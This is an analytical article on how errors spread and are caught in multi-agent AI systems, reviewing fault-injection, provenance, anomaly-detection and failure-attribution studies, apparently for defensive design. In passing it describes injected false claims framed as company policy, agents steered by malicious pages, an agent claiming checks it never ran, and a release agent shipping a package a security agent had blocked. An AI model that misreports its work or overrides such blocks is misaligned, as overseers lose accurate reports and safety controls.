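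Some systems go further and hide the contents of messages from the bus. SLIM, a messaging system from the open-source project AGNTCY (2026), encrypts messages so that only the members of a conversation can read them. The servers in between forward messages by address, so their operators could record that the research agent wrote to the analysis agent at 10:14, but not what it wrote. A company that wants both secrecy and an audit would have to add a recording program as a member of each conversation, or rely on copies that the agents keep.

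Buzz mixes the two approaches. It encrypts agents' memories and cost records, so the server stores them but can read only their destination. It also encrypts live data on agents' activity and doesn't store it. An auditor with access to the server could read the ordinary channels but not an agent's memories.

*Nostr for Agents* recommends public feeds for finding partners and encrypted channels for the details of the work. This suits agents from competing firms, but it makes errors harder to catch, because another agent would need to see details such as a supplier's price to check them.

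### More readers, for better and worse

Opening a channel to more agents adds readers who might object to a mistake, but they might also repeat it. Suppose nine agents read the message about the quote, and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing the error. The formula for independent checks gives a 61% chance that at least one notices. If only one of the nine can open the PDF, and the others have no way of noticing, the chance is 10%, and any of the other eight may still put 84,000 in its own budget. An objection also has to come before anyone acts on the message, since an objection on Thursday doesn't undo an order placed on Wednesday.

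Earlier results are mixed. Planted falsehoods spread further in Jamshidi's fully connected group than in the ring, but Kim and colleagues found fewer factual errors in groups whose members debated. Neither experiment varied only the openness of a channel. Two fault-injection studies, which deliberately broke parts of working systems, come somewhat closer to testing what a shared record does.

### What MAS-FIRE found

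Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected fifteen types of fault into three existing systems. Eight types occur inside one agent:

- Planning: a plan that nobody can carry out, or the loss of essential information
- Memory: forgetting earlier observations, or an input too long for the context
- Reasoning: hallucination
- Tool use: the wrong tool, the wrong format or the wrong values

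The other seven concern the group:

- Configuration: muddled roles, or an instruction to trust other agents blindly
- Instructions: contradictory or vague requests from the user
- Communication: floods of repeated messages, endless loops, or messages sent to agents they don't concern

The researchers injected faults by altering prompts, rewriting agents' outputs on the way to the next agent, or interfering with the routing. They then measured robustness by taking the tasks a system had solved without faults and calculating the share it still solved with one.

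MetaGPT wrote code in a linear sequence of roles with a shared message pool. Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and a judge agent sent faulty answers back for revision. In Camel, two agents took turns to shop on a simulated website. Each of the three systems ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3.

The result most relevant to a message bus is that MetaGPT kept a robustness above 90% when an agent lost essential information, while Camel kept about 67%. Jia and colleagues credit MetaGPT's shared pool, from which later agents could retrieve what was missing. This explanation is reasonable but unproven, since the two systems also differed in their tasks and structure. Camel had also solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks without any fault. With one attempt per task, some of those successes were probably lucky, and a few would have failed on a second attempt even without a fault.

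The same shared pool did much less against false information. When the researchers injected hallucinations into MetaGPT, robustness was 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. A pool can supply a fact that an agent lost, but if it contains both a true and a false statement, some agent has to notice the conflict. GPT-5 noticed more often, by comparing messages with the original task. The misread quote would be even harder to catch, because the task description doesn't include the price.

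Jia and colleagues also compare MetaGPT's linear workflow with Table-Critic's loop. The ranges cover the two models and, for the instructions, both types of fault:

| Injected fault | MetaGPT (linear) | Table-Critic (loop with a judge) |
|---|---|---|
| A plan nobody can carry out | 44–56% | Above 89% |
| Muddled roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | Up to 14% | 17–41% |
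| Blind trust | 0% | 6–71% |

The loop did better throughout, which suggests that sending work back for revision helps more than a shared record alone. The caution about different tasks applies here too, because a wrong answer about a table may be easier to revise than a faulty plan for a program. The loop helped least when the error was in the user's own request, presumably because the judge had no better version to compare it with.

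In Table-Critic, the researchers told the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally and then put errors into that agent's reasoning. The system solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved before with GPT-5, and 71% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often disobeyed it and checked the reasoning anyway. MetaGPT and Camel both fell to 0%.

These figures don't measure how often agents trust each other too much in ordinary work, because the researchers instructed them to do so. They do indicate how much the systems depended on agents questioning their inputs. MetaGPT kept all its messages in a shared pool, but this did not prevent any of its tasks from failing once its agents were instructed not to doubt those messages.

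### A second route to the evidence

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested what happens when messages between agents are lost or damaged. They ran 100 tasks, including web tasks, software repair and office work, in three arrangements of agents, for more than 29,000 runs. In the sequential arrangement, a worker sent its evidence to a verifier, which passed its result to a deciding agent. The flat arrangement added a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegated the work and received the evidence.

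After a fault, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, against 3.3% for the sequential one and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The direct line carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so this tested a backup route rather than an open channel. When the fault occurred before the worker's evidence reached the direct line, the flat arrangement's advantage was at most 0.7 percentage points. The same limit applies to the misread quote, because the research agent made the error before posting anything and every route would have carried 84,000.

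The extra route also reduced some kinds of failure much more than others. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent when the system carries on after the fault without rejecting anything and then gets the task wrong. Among runs with complete records, total failures fell from 94.6% in the sequential arrangement to 32.1% in the flat one, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. The worst cases were messages that arrived with parts missing but still looked normal, and 76.2% of the failures they caused were silent.

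A smaller test added a step that checked the evidence and fetched it again if something was wrong. In the sequential arrangement, this raised successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 18 when the fault affected only the first delivery. When the fault also affected the new delivery, all 18 failed. Going back to the source recovered the right information, but resending the damaged evidence repeated the damage. On a message bus, an agent has to open the PDF to get a new reading of the price, because rereading the log only gives it another copy.

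### What an open record costs

A shared channel can fill up with repeated messages, which Jia and colleagues call a message storm. In their example, an agent that has finished page 4 of a website receives three copies of the instruction to open the next page, so it ends up on page 7. MetaGPT discards duplicates and lets agents receive only the kinds of message they need, and its robustness stayed above 93% in all the communication tests. The other two systems have no component for passing messages in this way, so the researchers couldn't test them.

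A duplicate filter compares message codes, so if five agents restate the same price in their own words, it treats each restatement as a new message. AG2's limits on how many messages an agent may send or receive would slow such a conversation, but they apply equally to an agent trying to post a correction.

Reading is expensive even without a storm. Suppose each of $n$ agents posts $m$ messages of $L$ tokens, and every agent reads the whole channel once. Together they read

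$$n^2 m L$$

tokens. With 20 messages each and 300 tokens per message, four agents read 96,000 tokens and ten agents read 600,000. Real agents read more, since the software usually sends the history again at each step. Models also find facts less reliably in long contexts, so the one message that questions the price could be easy to miss. Summaries shorten the history at the risk of losing the doubt.

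Confidential information is harder to protect in a record that many agents can read and nobody can delete from. The supplier's quote may include a discount that other suppliers' agents shouldn't see, and an employee may paste a customer's medical details into the wrong channel. Restricting the channel afterwards doesn't help if agents have already copied the text into their notes. One common solution is to encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy the key when the company has to remove the contents. A hash chain over the encrypted text stays valid, but nobody can read the entry again, not even an investigator who needs to know where a price came from.

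## Tracing a claim back to its evidence

According to the fourth premise, a shared record also makes claims traceable. A log like AG2's records who sent each message, but one message can contain claims from several sources. For example, the analysis agent wrote the message that gives a budget of 105,600 euros, but the equipment price came from the research agent's reading of a PDF, the 12,000 euros for installation may have come from an earlier project, and the 10% for contingencies is probably company policy. Looking up who sent the total correctly identifies the analysis agent but doesn't help find the mistake.

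### From the report to the PDF, and forward again

Backward tracing starts with a doubtful statement and looks for its sources. Suppose a manager doubts the report's statement that the project will cost "roughly 105,000 euros". An investigator could work back like this:

1. Check what the writing agent had received. The budget it was given shows a total of 105,600, so the agent presumably rounded it.
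2. Open the budget, which adds 84,000 and 12,000, then 10%.
3. Search the channel for 84,000 and find the research agent's message from 10:14.
4. Open the research agent's own action log, because the channel log doesn't contain the documents it read. Find the call that opened the PDF and the text that the tool returned.
5. Open the PDF, which gives 48,000.

The error came from the PDF reader if the tool returned 84,000, and from the model if it returned 48,000. A company that has deleted the action log can still correct the price, but it won't know whether to fix the reader or the model.

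Forward tracing starts with a known error and looks for everything that depends on it. This is usually harder. A document may name its sources, but it can't name the later documents that will use it. The investigator needs links that the agents recorded at the time, or has to search. A search for "84,000" would find the message, the budget and the saved memory entry, but it would miss the report, which contains only the rounded total. These are the items to correct:

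| Item | What it contains | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent's message, 10:14 | 84,000 euros | Post a correction that refers to it |
| Memory entry, 3 March | 84,000 euros | Mark it as replaced and link it to the new entry |
| Budget, 4 March | 105,600 euros | Recalculate it, which gives 66,000 |
| Report | "roughly 105,000 euros, most of it for equipment" | Change the figure |
| Review agent's approval | Approval of the wrong report | Withdraw it and repeat the review with the PDF |
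| Later notes and budgets | Anything taken from the memory entry | Trace each one forward in turn |
| Decisions | Perhaps no figure at all | Ask the people responsible to decide again |

Forward tracing finds what depends on the error, but some of that may still be right. For example, equipment also makes up most of the correct budget, so the second half of the report's sentence can stay.

Decisions are the hardest to find. Suppose the manager thought 105,000 euros was too much and had the old cooling unit repaired instead. The repair order has no words or numbers in common with the quote. *From Spark to Fire* calls this implicit reliance, meaning that a conclusion would no longer hold without the false claim. A text search can't detect it, so the company can trace the repair back to the quote only if somebody wrote down the reason for it.

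### A refund with proof attached

Senders can also attach evidence to a message, which saves the receiver from tracing it later. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for this called Proof-Carrying Messages. In its main example, agent A asks agent B to refund 120 dollars on order 81. A adds that Alice approved refunds of up to 200 dollars for this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that A fetched the order from a particular server. B has only A's word for this. A may have reported a failed test as a success, or a malicious web page may have steered A. A's signature wouldn't help, because A can sign false claims too.

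PCM handles the request in these steps:

1. A separate service, the signer, holds the keys and writes the log. A can do neither. Each of A's tool calls goes to the signer first, which allows it, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision.
2. For calls that matter, another program, the executor, runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. The signer marks such results differently from those that A reports about its own work.
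3. A picks the log records that support each claim. Each record comes with a short proof that it belongs to the log. The log combines the records' fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, so a proof needs four fingerprints in a log of nine records and twenty in a log of a million.
4. The signer signs the whole message, including the attached records, and will do so only under A's own identity.
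5. B checks the signature, the proofs and the records without contacting anyone, and grades each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim supported only by A's own report can never count as proven.

B needs three linked records as evidence of Alice's approval: the call that A proposed, the question that the signer put to Alice, and her answer. All three are necessary because agents name their own tool calls. A could name an ordinary file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then show B her approval. Alice's permission is also limited to 200 dollars, order 81 and one hour.

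In Ghosh's demonstration, B accepts the request for 120 dollars. If A adds the claim about the tests without evidence, B still accepts the message but marks that claim as unproven. If A alters one record or asks for 500 dollars, B rejects the message.

### How PCM performed

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file writes and approvals. Of these, 712 made false claims of sixteen kinds, including invented events, forged records and expired permissions. The receiver rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10, or 1.4%. The ordinary Agent2Agent protocol, which doesn't check such claims, accepted all 712. Ghosh's models of six existing protocols each accepted between 504 and 712, and a receiver that applied three of them at once accepted 365.

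The ten lies that PCM accepted all cited real but outdated evidence. In five, the message cited a passing test run, but the code had since changed and the tests had failed. In the other five, an agent had written a file twice and cited the first version. Ghosh suggests having receivers refuse old evidence, and has designed a version of PCM in which the sender must show every record since the one it cites.

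PCM met two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance. No claim that rested only on an agent's own report counted as proven, and two separately written checking programs agreed on every message. PCM missed the target of accepting no lies. It also proved only 76 of 78 honest claims, below the 99% target, because the executor recorded a web server's "not found" reply as a failure even though the agent had reached the server.

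The overhead is modest. A message with one claim and its proof is four to six kilobytes, about seven to thirteen times its size without the proof. The sender waits about a second for the proof, and checking it takes about a millisecond.

The test's main weakness is that Ghosh designed the protocol, the lies and the models of competing protocols. An earlier version of PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, including six in which the sender used an approval given for a smaller or different request, such as a 5-dollar approval for a 50-dollar refund. Ghosh fixed these faults and then tested PCM on an enlarged version of the same collection. The 1.4% rate therefore applies to lies that Ghosh had already studied, and an attacker with new ideas might do better.

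### Claims that PCM can't prove

The current version can prove four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a server, and that it wrote a file. It cannot prove that a PDF gives a particular price. The research agent could prove that it had contacted the supplier's server, but it would have to put the 84,000 euros in the free text of the message, which is signed but not checked for truth. The analysis agent would then receive a wrong price alongside genuine proof of the server contact, and might take that proof as support for the price.

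Other statements that matter in an office have the same problem:

| Statement | The nearest thing PCM can prove | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The quote totals 84,000 euros" | The agent reached the supplier's server | The agent may have misread the PDF |
| "The budget is 105,600 euros" | The agent wrote a file with this content | The calculation may start from a wrong price |
| "This supplier is reliable" | A named person approved a request | The person may be mistaken about the supplier |
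| "The software works" | A particular test command ran without an error | The tests may cover very little |
| "No other quote arrived" | Nothing | The sender chooses which records to show |

A tool's own mistake also goes undetected. If the PDF reader turns 48,000 into 84,000, the executor correctly records that the tool ran without an error. Ghosh mentions that a future type of claim could carry a certificate that a mathematical proof checker verifies. Such a certificate could check the budget's arithmetic, but the arithmetic was already correct. To catch the wrong price, someone has to compare it with the document, which means rereading the document if the scan is poor.

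With PCM, receivers also have to trust the signer instead of the agent. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log records until the receivers remove that key.

### Following single claims through a conversation

PCM requires the sender to state its claims in a fixed format, but most messages between agents are ordinary prose. *From Spark to Fire* describes software that sits between the agents and splits each message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. For example, "The supplier quoted 84,000 euros and can deliver in May" contains two such claims. The software stores each claim in a lineage graph, with its source, its timestamp and links to the claims it supports or contradicts.

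The software then compares each new claim with those already confirmed. If the new claim follows from them, the software forwards it to the next agent. If it contradicts them, the software returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence. Otherwise, the claim is uncertain, and its handling depends on the setting. The setting that uses the least compute forwards uncertain claims with a warning tag, and the strictest checks them all against outside evidence. An intermediate setting checks only those from influential agents, such as the ones that summarise or make decisions.

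The misread price would probably count as uncertain, since no confirmed claim would mention it. With the intermediate setting, the research agent wouldn't count as influential, so its claim would be passed on with a tag. The software might also fail to link the price to the budget, because it uses a small model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and "the project will cost 105,600 euros" doesn't follow from the price alone.

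The researchers first measured how far a false claim spreads without this software. In each of six frameworks for building groups of agents, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some groups with a reviewer. They also fitted a simple model of the spread, in which agents dropped the false claim at a rate of at most 2.5% per round, too slowly to rely on the error fading by itself.

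Correcting a false claim later also means correcting more material based on it. If somebody intervened at the second step of the workflow, the group had produced one round of such material. By the sixth step, it had produced 3.9 rounds on average. These figures measure how much material would need correcting, not how well the correction would work.

In another test, an attacker inserted false claims into messages. The claims rarely reached the final product without any framing, but when the attacker added a phrase such as "per company policy", they did so in 85% to 100% of tasks in five of the six frameworks. The agents evidently gave weight to a stated origin they hadn't checked, so a false provenance label can be more harmful than no label.

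The researchers then tried the software on three of the frameworks. The table gives averages over the types of attack:

| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Results free of it and usable | Tokens per usable, clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Lineage graph, cheapest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Lineage graph, intermediate setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
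| Lineage graph, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Some cases were worse than the averages suggest. With the cheapest setting, one framework kept the claim out of only 58% of results when the attacker presented it as company policy.

The most useful result for this premise comes from a test that switched off parts of the defence. Without the part that blocks messages and sends them back, the software still split and screened claims, but only 3.1% of results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Labelling a claim as false in a record did almost nothing to stop other agents from using it.

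These results depend on outside evidence from a knowledge base that the researchers built for the checks. A company would need one that contained the supplier's quote. The software can rebuild a lineage graph from old logs, which would help an investigator, but the experiments tested the defence only while the agents were working.

### GUARDIAN and the odd one out

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses a coarser method that follows agents instead of claims. It treats a conversation as a graph that grows with each round. Each point is one agent's whole message in that round, and lines connect it to the messages that the agent had read. A neural network learns to compress this graph and rebuild it. A message gets a higher anomaly score if the network rebuilds it or its connections badly. The system removes at most one agent per round, the one with the highest score.

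In one example, four agents calculate how many red marbles are in a bag. After the first round, two have the correct answer, 8, and the other two have 5.95 and 6. GUARDIAN then removes one of the wrong agents, and it removes the other after the second round. The remaining two agree on 8.

In a test with spreading hallucinations, GPT-3.5 solved 56.2% of mathematics problems correctly with GUARDIAN, compared with 40.8% with the best competing method. The gain was much smaller for GPT-4o on general-knowledge questions, at 84.9% against 83.3%. Between 8% and 31% of GUARDIAN's detections were false alarms, depending on the task and the type of error. Increasing the number of agents from four to seven lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 56.2% to 45.5%, which was still higher than with the competing methods. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer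 errors that stand out.

GUARDIAN would probably struggle with the misread price, since a message with one wrong number looks almost the same as the correct one. It could even flag the correct message if three agents repeat 84,000 and a fourth opens the PDF and reports 48,000, because the fourth agent's message is the unusual one.

### How often an audit finds the right step

Even with a complete log, somebody has to work out which entry caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, to test this. For each failure, three experts identified the decisive error, meaning a step that would have turned the failure into a success if the agent had acted correctly. When several steps qualified, they chose the earliest. In the cooling-unit report, a correct reading of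 the PDF would have saved the result, and so would a review agent that opened the PDF. The decisive error is therefore the misreading, because it came first.

The experts spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. They sometimes had to visit the websites that an agent had used, to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

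Language models did much worse on the same logs. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the logs of the one carefully hand-built system, the best method named the right step in only 8.8% of cases. Some methods did worse than random guessing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a full and accurate log can support a mistaken account of the failure when investigators are bad at finding causes.

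This also affects the second premise. If a company let such a method assign blame for each failure and update the agents' track records automatically, nearly half of the new entries would be against the wrong agent at an accuracy of 53.5%. Finding the right agent can also be easier than it sounds. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong one of that agent's many steps.

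Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, found that knowing which steps depend on which isn't enough. In their example, a program correctly calculates that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that goes into the final answer. A dependency graph links this wrong answer to the program's correct output.

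Their method estimates which earlier steps each step depends on and uses these estimates to choose which handoffs to inspect, with at most two sources per step. For each handoff, it judges whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an earlier error or repaired one. A final judgement considers the whole run, including steps that weren't inspected.

Guo and colleagues tested it on 1,228 failed runs, some with natural errors and some with planted ones. It found the decisive step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a model that reads the whole log at once. Dependency information alone gave mixed results, and the inspections added 2.4 to 3.4 points in the four sets where the researchers measured this. In three sets, inspecting selected handoffs worked at least as well as inspecting all of them, with 13% to 23% as many inspections. So a record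 of dependencies seems most useful for deciding which handoffs to inspect.

To trace the misread price, this method would have to assess the handoff from the PDF to the research agent, which it can do only if the log contains the PDF's text. It might also attribute an error to the analysis agent, because one of the method's error types is adopting information without checking it.

Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, replaces the large language model with a lightweight program that scores each step, and reports better results than language models on Who&When with 79% less computing time than the fastest language model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports the best step accuracy for its own method, but finds that all the methods it compares are still much better at identifying the agent than the step. *AgentHallu* (2026) focuses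 on hallucinations, which it divides into errors in planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use and interaction with people. It asks the auditing model to find the step and explain the cause. These studies mostly measure their own methods, so it is hard to tell which would work best on a company's logs.

### What the guidance recommends

The logging advice in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would have helped with the misread price if the company had taken "relevant context" to include the text that the PDF tool returned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises investigators to blame the earliest failure that the trace supports, because the last visible error is often only where the problem came to light. It also advises them to base their list of failure types on traces from their own system.

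How far anyone can follow a trace depends on who owns the logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for an Australian government department, distinguishes three situations: a single organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. It advises companies to work out which situation applies before they choose controls or decide whether to deploy the system.

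The warehouse company can open every log if all the agents are its own. When the supplier's agent sends the quote, the supplier owns the record of how that agent arrived at the price, and the company can see it only if their agreement allows it. On the open internet, there may be no record, or nobody to ask for it.

The guidance also warns that messages between agents could gradually become unreadable to people. Ghosh describes an early version of this, in which agents exchange parts of a model's internal state instead of text. A draft extension to PCM would let the receiver check that the data matches what the sender declared, but Ghosh concedes that this doesn't prove what the data means. An investigator could then show that the research agent sent the analysis agent a particular block of numbers at 10:14, but still be unable to find the price in it.

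## Agents checking each other's work

An audit can start only after somebody doubts a figure. The fifth premise is that agents will check each other's claims and catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. The warehouse pipeline included a check, but the review agent never had the quote.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect more from peers. It models people and language models as a network that passes statements around. Some true statements turn false, authors repair some of the false ones, and the network settles at a modest error rate. Invented statements raise that rate, but if an outside reviewer has even a small chance of catching each false claim, most statements end up true. The model assumes that the reviewer has this chance. Whether real agents do depends on whether they check at all, and on what they look at when they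 check.

### What a check consults

The table lists five kinds of check, starting with the one that consults the least evidence.

| Check | What the checker consults | Would it find the misread quote? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the output for plausibility | The text and the model's general knowledge | No, because 84,000 euros is a believable price |
| Compare it with other agents' answers | Messages from the other agents | Only if another agent has read the PDF for itself |
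| Redo the work | The same inputs the author had | Not if it redoes the budget; possibly if it redoes the reading of the PDF |
| Return to the source | The PDF | Yes, if the checker reads the scan correctly |
| Run a test | A result that doesn't depend on any agent's opinion | Yes, if the test adds up the separate items and compares the sum with the total |

Models can often spot a wrong figure by judging whether it is plausible, without seeing its source. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) planted 346 wrong figures in material from US companies' financial filings and asked five models to find them without access to the filings. The weakest model found 51.4% and the strongest 87.0%. Wrong percentages were easier to spot than wrong dollar amounts, because a percentage that is off by several points often looks odd, while a large company's costs could easily be an eighth higher.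 The models may also have remembered something about these companies, which wouldn't help them check unpublished figures. The detection rates don't measure how many correct figures the models would also have flagged.

Redoing the work catches mistakes in the steps the checker repeats. A second analysis agent would get 105,600 euros again, because the first one added correctly. Tests can be much stronger, as MetaGPT's gain from running its own code suggests, but someone has to find a test that applies. The simplest test for the quote is to add the items, 30,000 and 18,000, but an agent must have copied them out. Asking the supplier to confirm a price of 84,000 euros would be a poor test, since a supplier who had quoted 48,000 might agree to the higher price.

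### Whether agents check without being told

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Echoing*, studied more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. The 488 scenarios fell into eight families, including legal drafting, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents shared a goal in some scenarios and had conflicting interests in others. They ran on recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own isolated machine, documents and passwords, and could reach the others only through messages.

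The researchers classified failures in three passes. Software first tagged events in the logs, such as an agent submitting its work before a colleague had replied. They then labelled behaviours and merged the labels until no new kinds appeared, which left twenty types of failure. Finally, they compared the important labels with records of what each agent had done on its machine, since an agent may claim to have fetched a file that it never opened.

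They found no case in which an agent fetched a document or queried a source again to test a colleague's factual claim. In one run, a coordinator accepted quotations that its colleagues had taken from news sites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. The answer happened to be right. Agents did sometimes repeat calculations, as when a buyer's agent in one negotiation reran the seller's arithmetic instead of copying it. But the facts behind a claim were checked only where the task's rules enforced it, for example by automatically failing a submission when two results differed too much.

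The tagging behind this finding relied partly on analysis agents and may have missed some checks, as Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge. They also make no claim about how often each failure occurs. The isolation made checking harder, because an agent could not open another agent's files directly. Within one company that had a shared folder, the review agent could open the PDF in a single step, though it would still have to think of doing so. Agents may also be more willing to question reasoning they can see than facts they would have to look up. In the *MAS-FIRE* experiments, for example, DeepSeek-V3 often checked another agent's reasoning even after the researchers had told it not to.

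Agents that lacked documents often didn't ask for them either. In the legal tasks, a lead agent could see a list of colleagues, some of whom held files it needed. Whether it contacted them depended mostly on whether the task description named the documents they held. One lead wrote that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, although a listed colleague had it and the lead had never asked. Other leads asked but submitted their work before the reply came, and this happened more often in larger teams.

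The warehouse company would do better to give its checking agent a specific instruction, such as "Open the quote in the project folder and compare its total with the equipment line." Software can then confirm that the agent opened the file. An agent told only to "check the report carefully" would probably just reread it and judge whether it seems plausible.

### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

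Some agents did notice problems. A shopper's agent wanted eight tents, and the warehouse had 40. The merchant's agent said it could promise only two, with the rest due in 18 days, but a public shipping board listed a carton of the same tent leaving the warehouse sooner. The shopper's agent pointed out the contradiction and asked for an explanation, but got none that resolved it and gave up on the purchase.

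In another scenario, an agent for an escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive, saw that the buyer and the seller had given different tracking numbers. It correctly refused to pay the seller. But it accepted the seller's unsupported claim that the parcel's postcode matched the order, though the seller's own record showed a different postcode. As a result, it held the $428 instead of refunding the buyer.

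*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to decide whether to trust what it received from its ability to produce a better answer if it doesn't. An analysis agent that noticed the items adding up to 48,000 could still use 84,000 in the budget because that was the stated total. It could also reject 84,000 and guess the correct total.

A checker that finds an error needs the power to stop it. In one software-release scenario, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped it anyway. The security agent had only sent a message. A gate would have stopped the release even if the release agent ignored the objection.

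### How an error changes as agents rewrite it

Singh and Pawar built a pipeline much like the warehouse company's, with a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. It answered 140 questions about companies' filings. After the researcher extracted the figures for each question, software changed two or three of them, moving dollar amounts up or down by 15% to 40%. Only the researcher could see the filings.

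In one illustration, a researcher agent reports that Boeing's cost of goods was 71.2 billion dollars, when it was 63.1 billion. The analyst turns this into an 8.3% increase. The writer reports "cost headwinds" and blames supply-chain disruptions, which gives the false figure an explanation. The reviewer finds the analysis well structured and approves it.

The paper calls these four forms of the error raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible. To measure how well each form could be detected, Singh and Pawar used two checkers at every stage. GPT-4o judged plausibility without the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with the known answers, the supporting evidence and the researcher's original output.

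| Output | Form of the error | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Raw fact | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | Derived | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | Narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | Invisible | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

At least one checker still found about three quarters of the errors in the last form, so "invisible" is too strong a name for it. Most of the loss in detection came when the analyst replaced facts with calculations and the writer replaced calculations with prose, and the reviewer's later step made almost no difference. A program can compare 71.2 billion with a filing, but to check "cost headwinds" it would first have to work out which number the phrase came from.

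### Gates at each handoff and a check at the end

A second experiment, with all four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared three arrangements. The first had no checks. The second ran the number-matching program once, on the finished report. The third ran it after each of the first three agents and attached a correction to any wrong figure before passing the text on.

| Measure | No check | Check at the end | Gates at the handoffs |
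|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check is run matters more than which tool is used, because the same program achieved almost nothing at the end but a great deal at the handoffs. They attribute this to agents destroying the evidence as they rewrite, as the warehouse's writing agent did when it left out the figure of 84,000.

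The comparison is less fair than it looks, though, because the check at the end could find errors but not correct them. No agent came after it, so the error survival rate was bound to be close to the rate with no check. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so a final check that sent the report back to the writer might have removed many of them. The experiment gives good evidence for gates at the handoffs, but weak evidence against a final check that can return the work.

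The gates also had the advantage of comparing the figures with known answers, which most companies don't have. The warehouse company would have to compare the research agent's message with the PDF, and a poor scan can mislead the checker as well as the agent. The gates allowed a difference of 2%, so they would miss smaller errors, which the experiment didn't include.

The quality score was lower because some reports had gaps where the gates had removed wrong figures. Only one of the gates' 266 interventions rejected a correct figure, but in 87 of them the next agent failed to replace the wrong figure with the right one. The model that scored the reports looked only at internal consistency, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap. Giving the next agent the relevant passage of the filing, rather than a note about the error, might help it supply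 the right figure.

### A hundred wrong figures

Applying the earlier formula for repeated checks, with each gate's own measured detection rate, predicts that 10.6% of errors get past all three gates. If the researcher passes on 100 wrong figures, the first gate catches 75.4% of them, leaving 24.6. The second catches 51.7% of those, leaving 11.9, and the third catches 10.7% of the remainder, leaving 10.6.

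The actual figure was 23.1%, more than twice as high. The three gates together caught 76.9% of errors, barely more than the first gate alone, so the later gates mostly found errors that the first had already found. The misses overlap because all the gates ran the same program. If the program can't match "71200" with "$71.2 billion" at the first handoff, it will probably fail on the same number at the second. The share of errors that reached the final reports was 16.2%, lower than the share the gates missed, presumably because the writer left out some of the wrong figures.

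The third gate may also work better than its 10.7% catch rate suggests. That rate seems to be a share of all 346 planted errors, but only 24.6% of the wrong figures were still in the writer's text by then. The third gate caught roughly 43% of those, compared with about 74% for the second gate and 78% for the first on the same basis. The first gate is still the best place to start, but the paper's claim that nearly 90% of errors become unrecoverable at the last handoff is stronger than these numbers support.

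### Corrections that arrive too late

Late checks can cause a separate problem when agents keep revising a shared estimate. Suppose the review agent reads the budget on Monday and writes, "Reduce the equipment price by 36,000." Meanwhile the analysis agent has found the mistake itself and changed the price from 84,000 to 48,000. If it then applies the review agent's correction, the price falls to 12,000. The next checker may object that this is far too low, and if its correction also arrives late, the price could end up too high again.

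*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) describes this with a model in which each agent's error moves towards its neighbours' errors, while a verifier pushes it towards zero on the basis of old information. For a single estimate, with no neighbours and no new errors, the model becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \beta x_{t-\delta},$$

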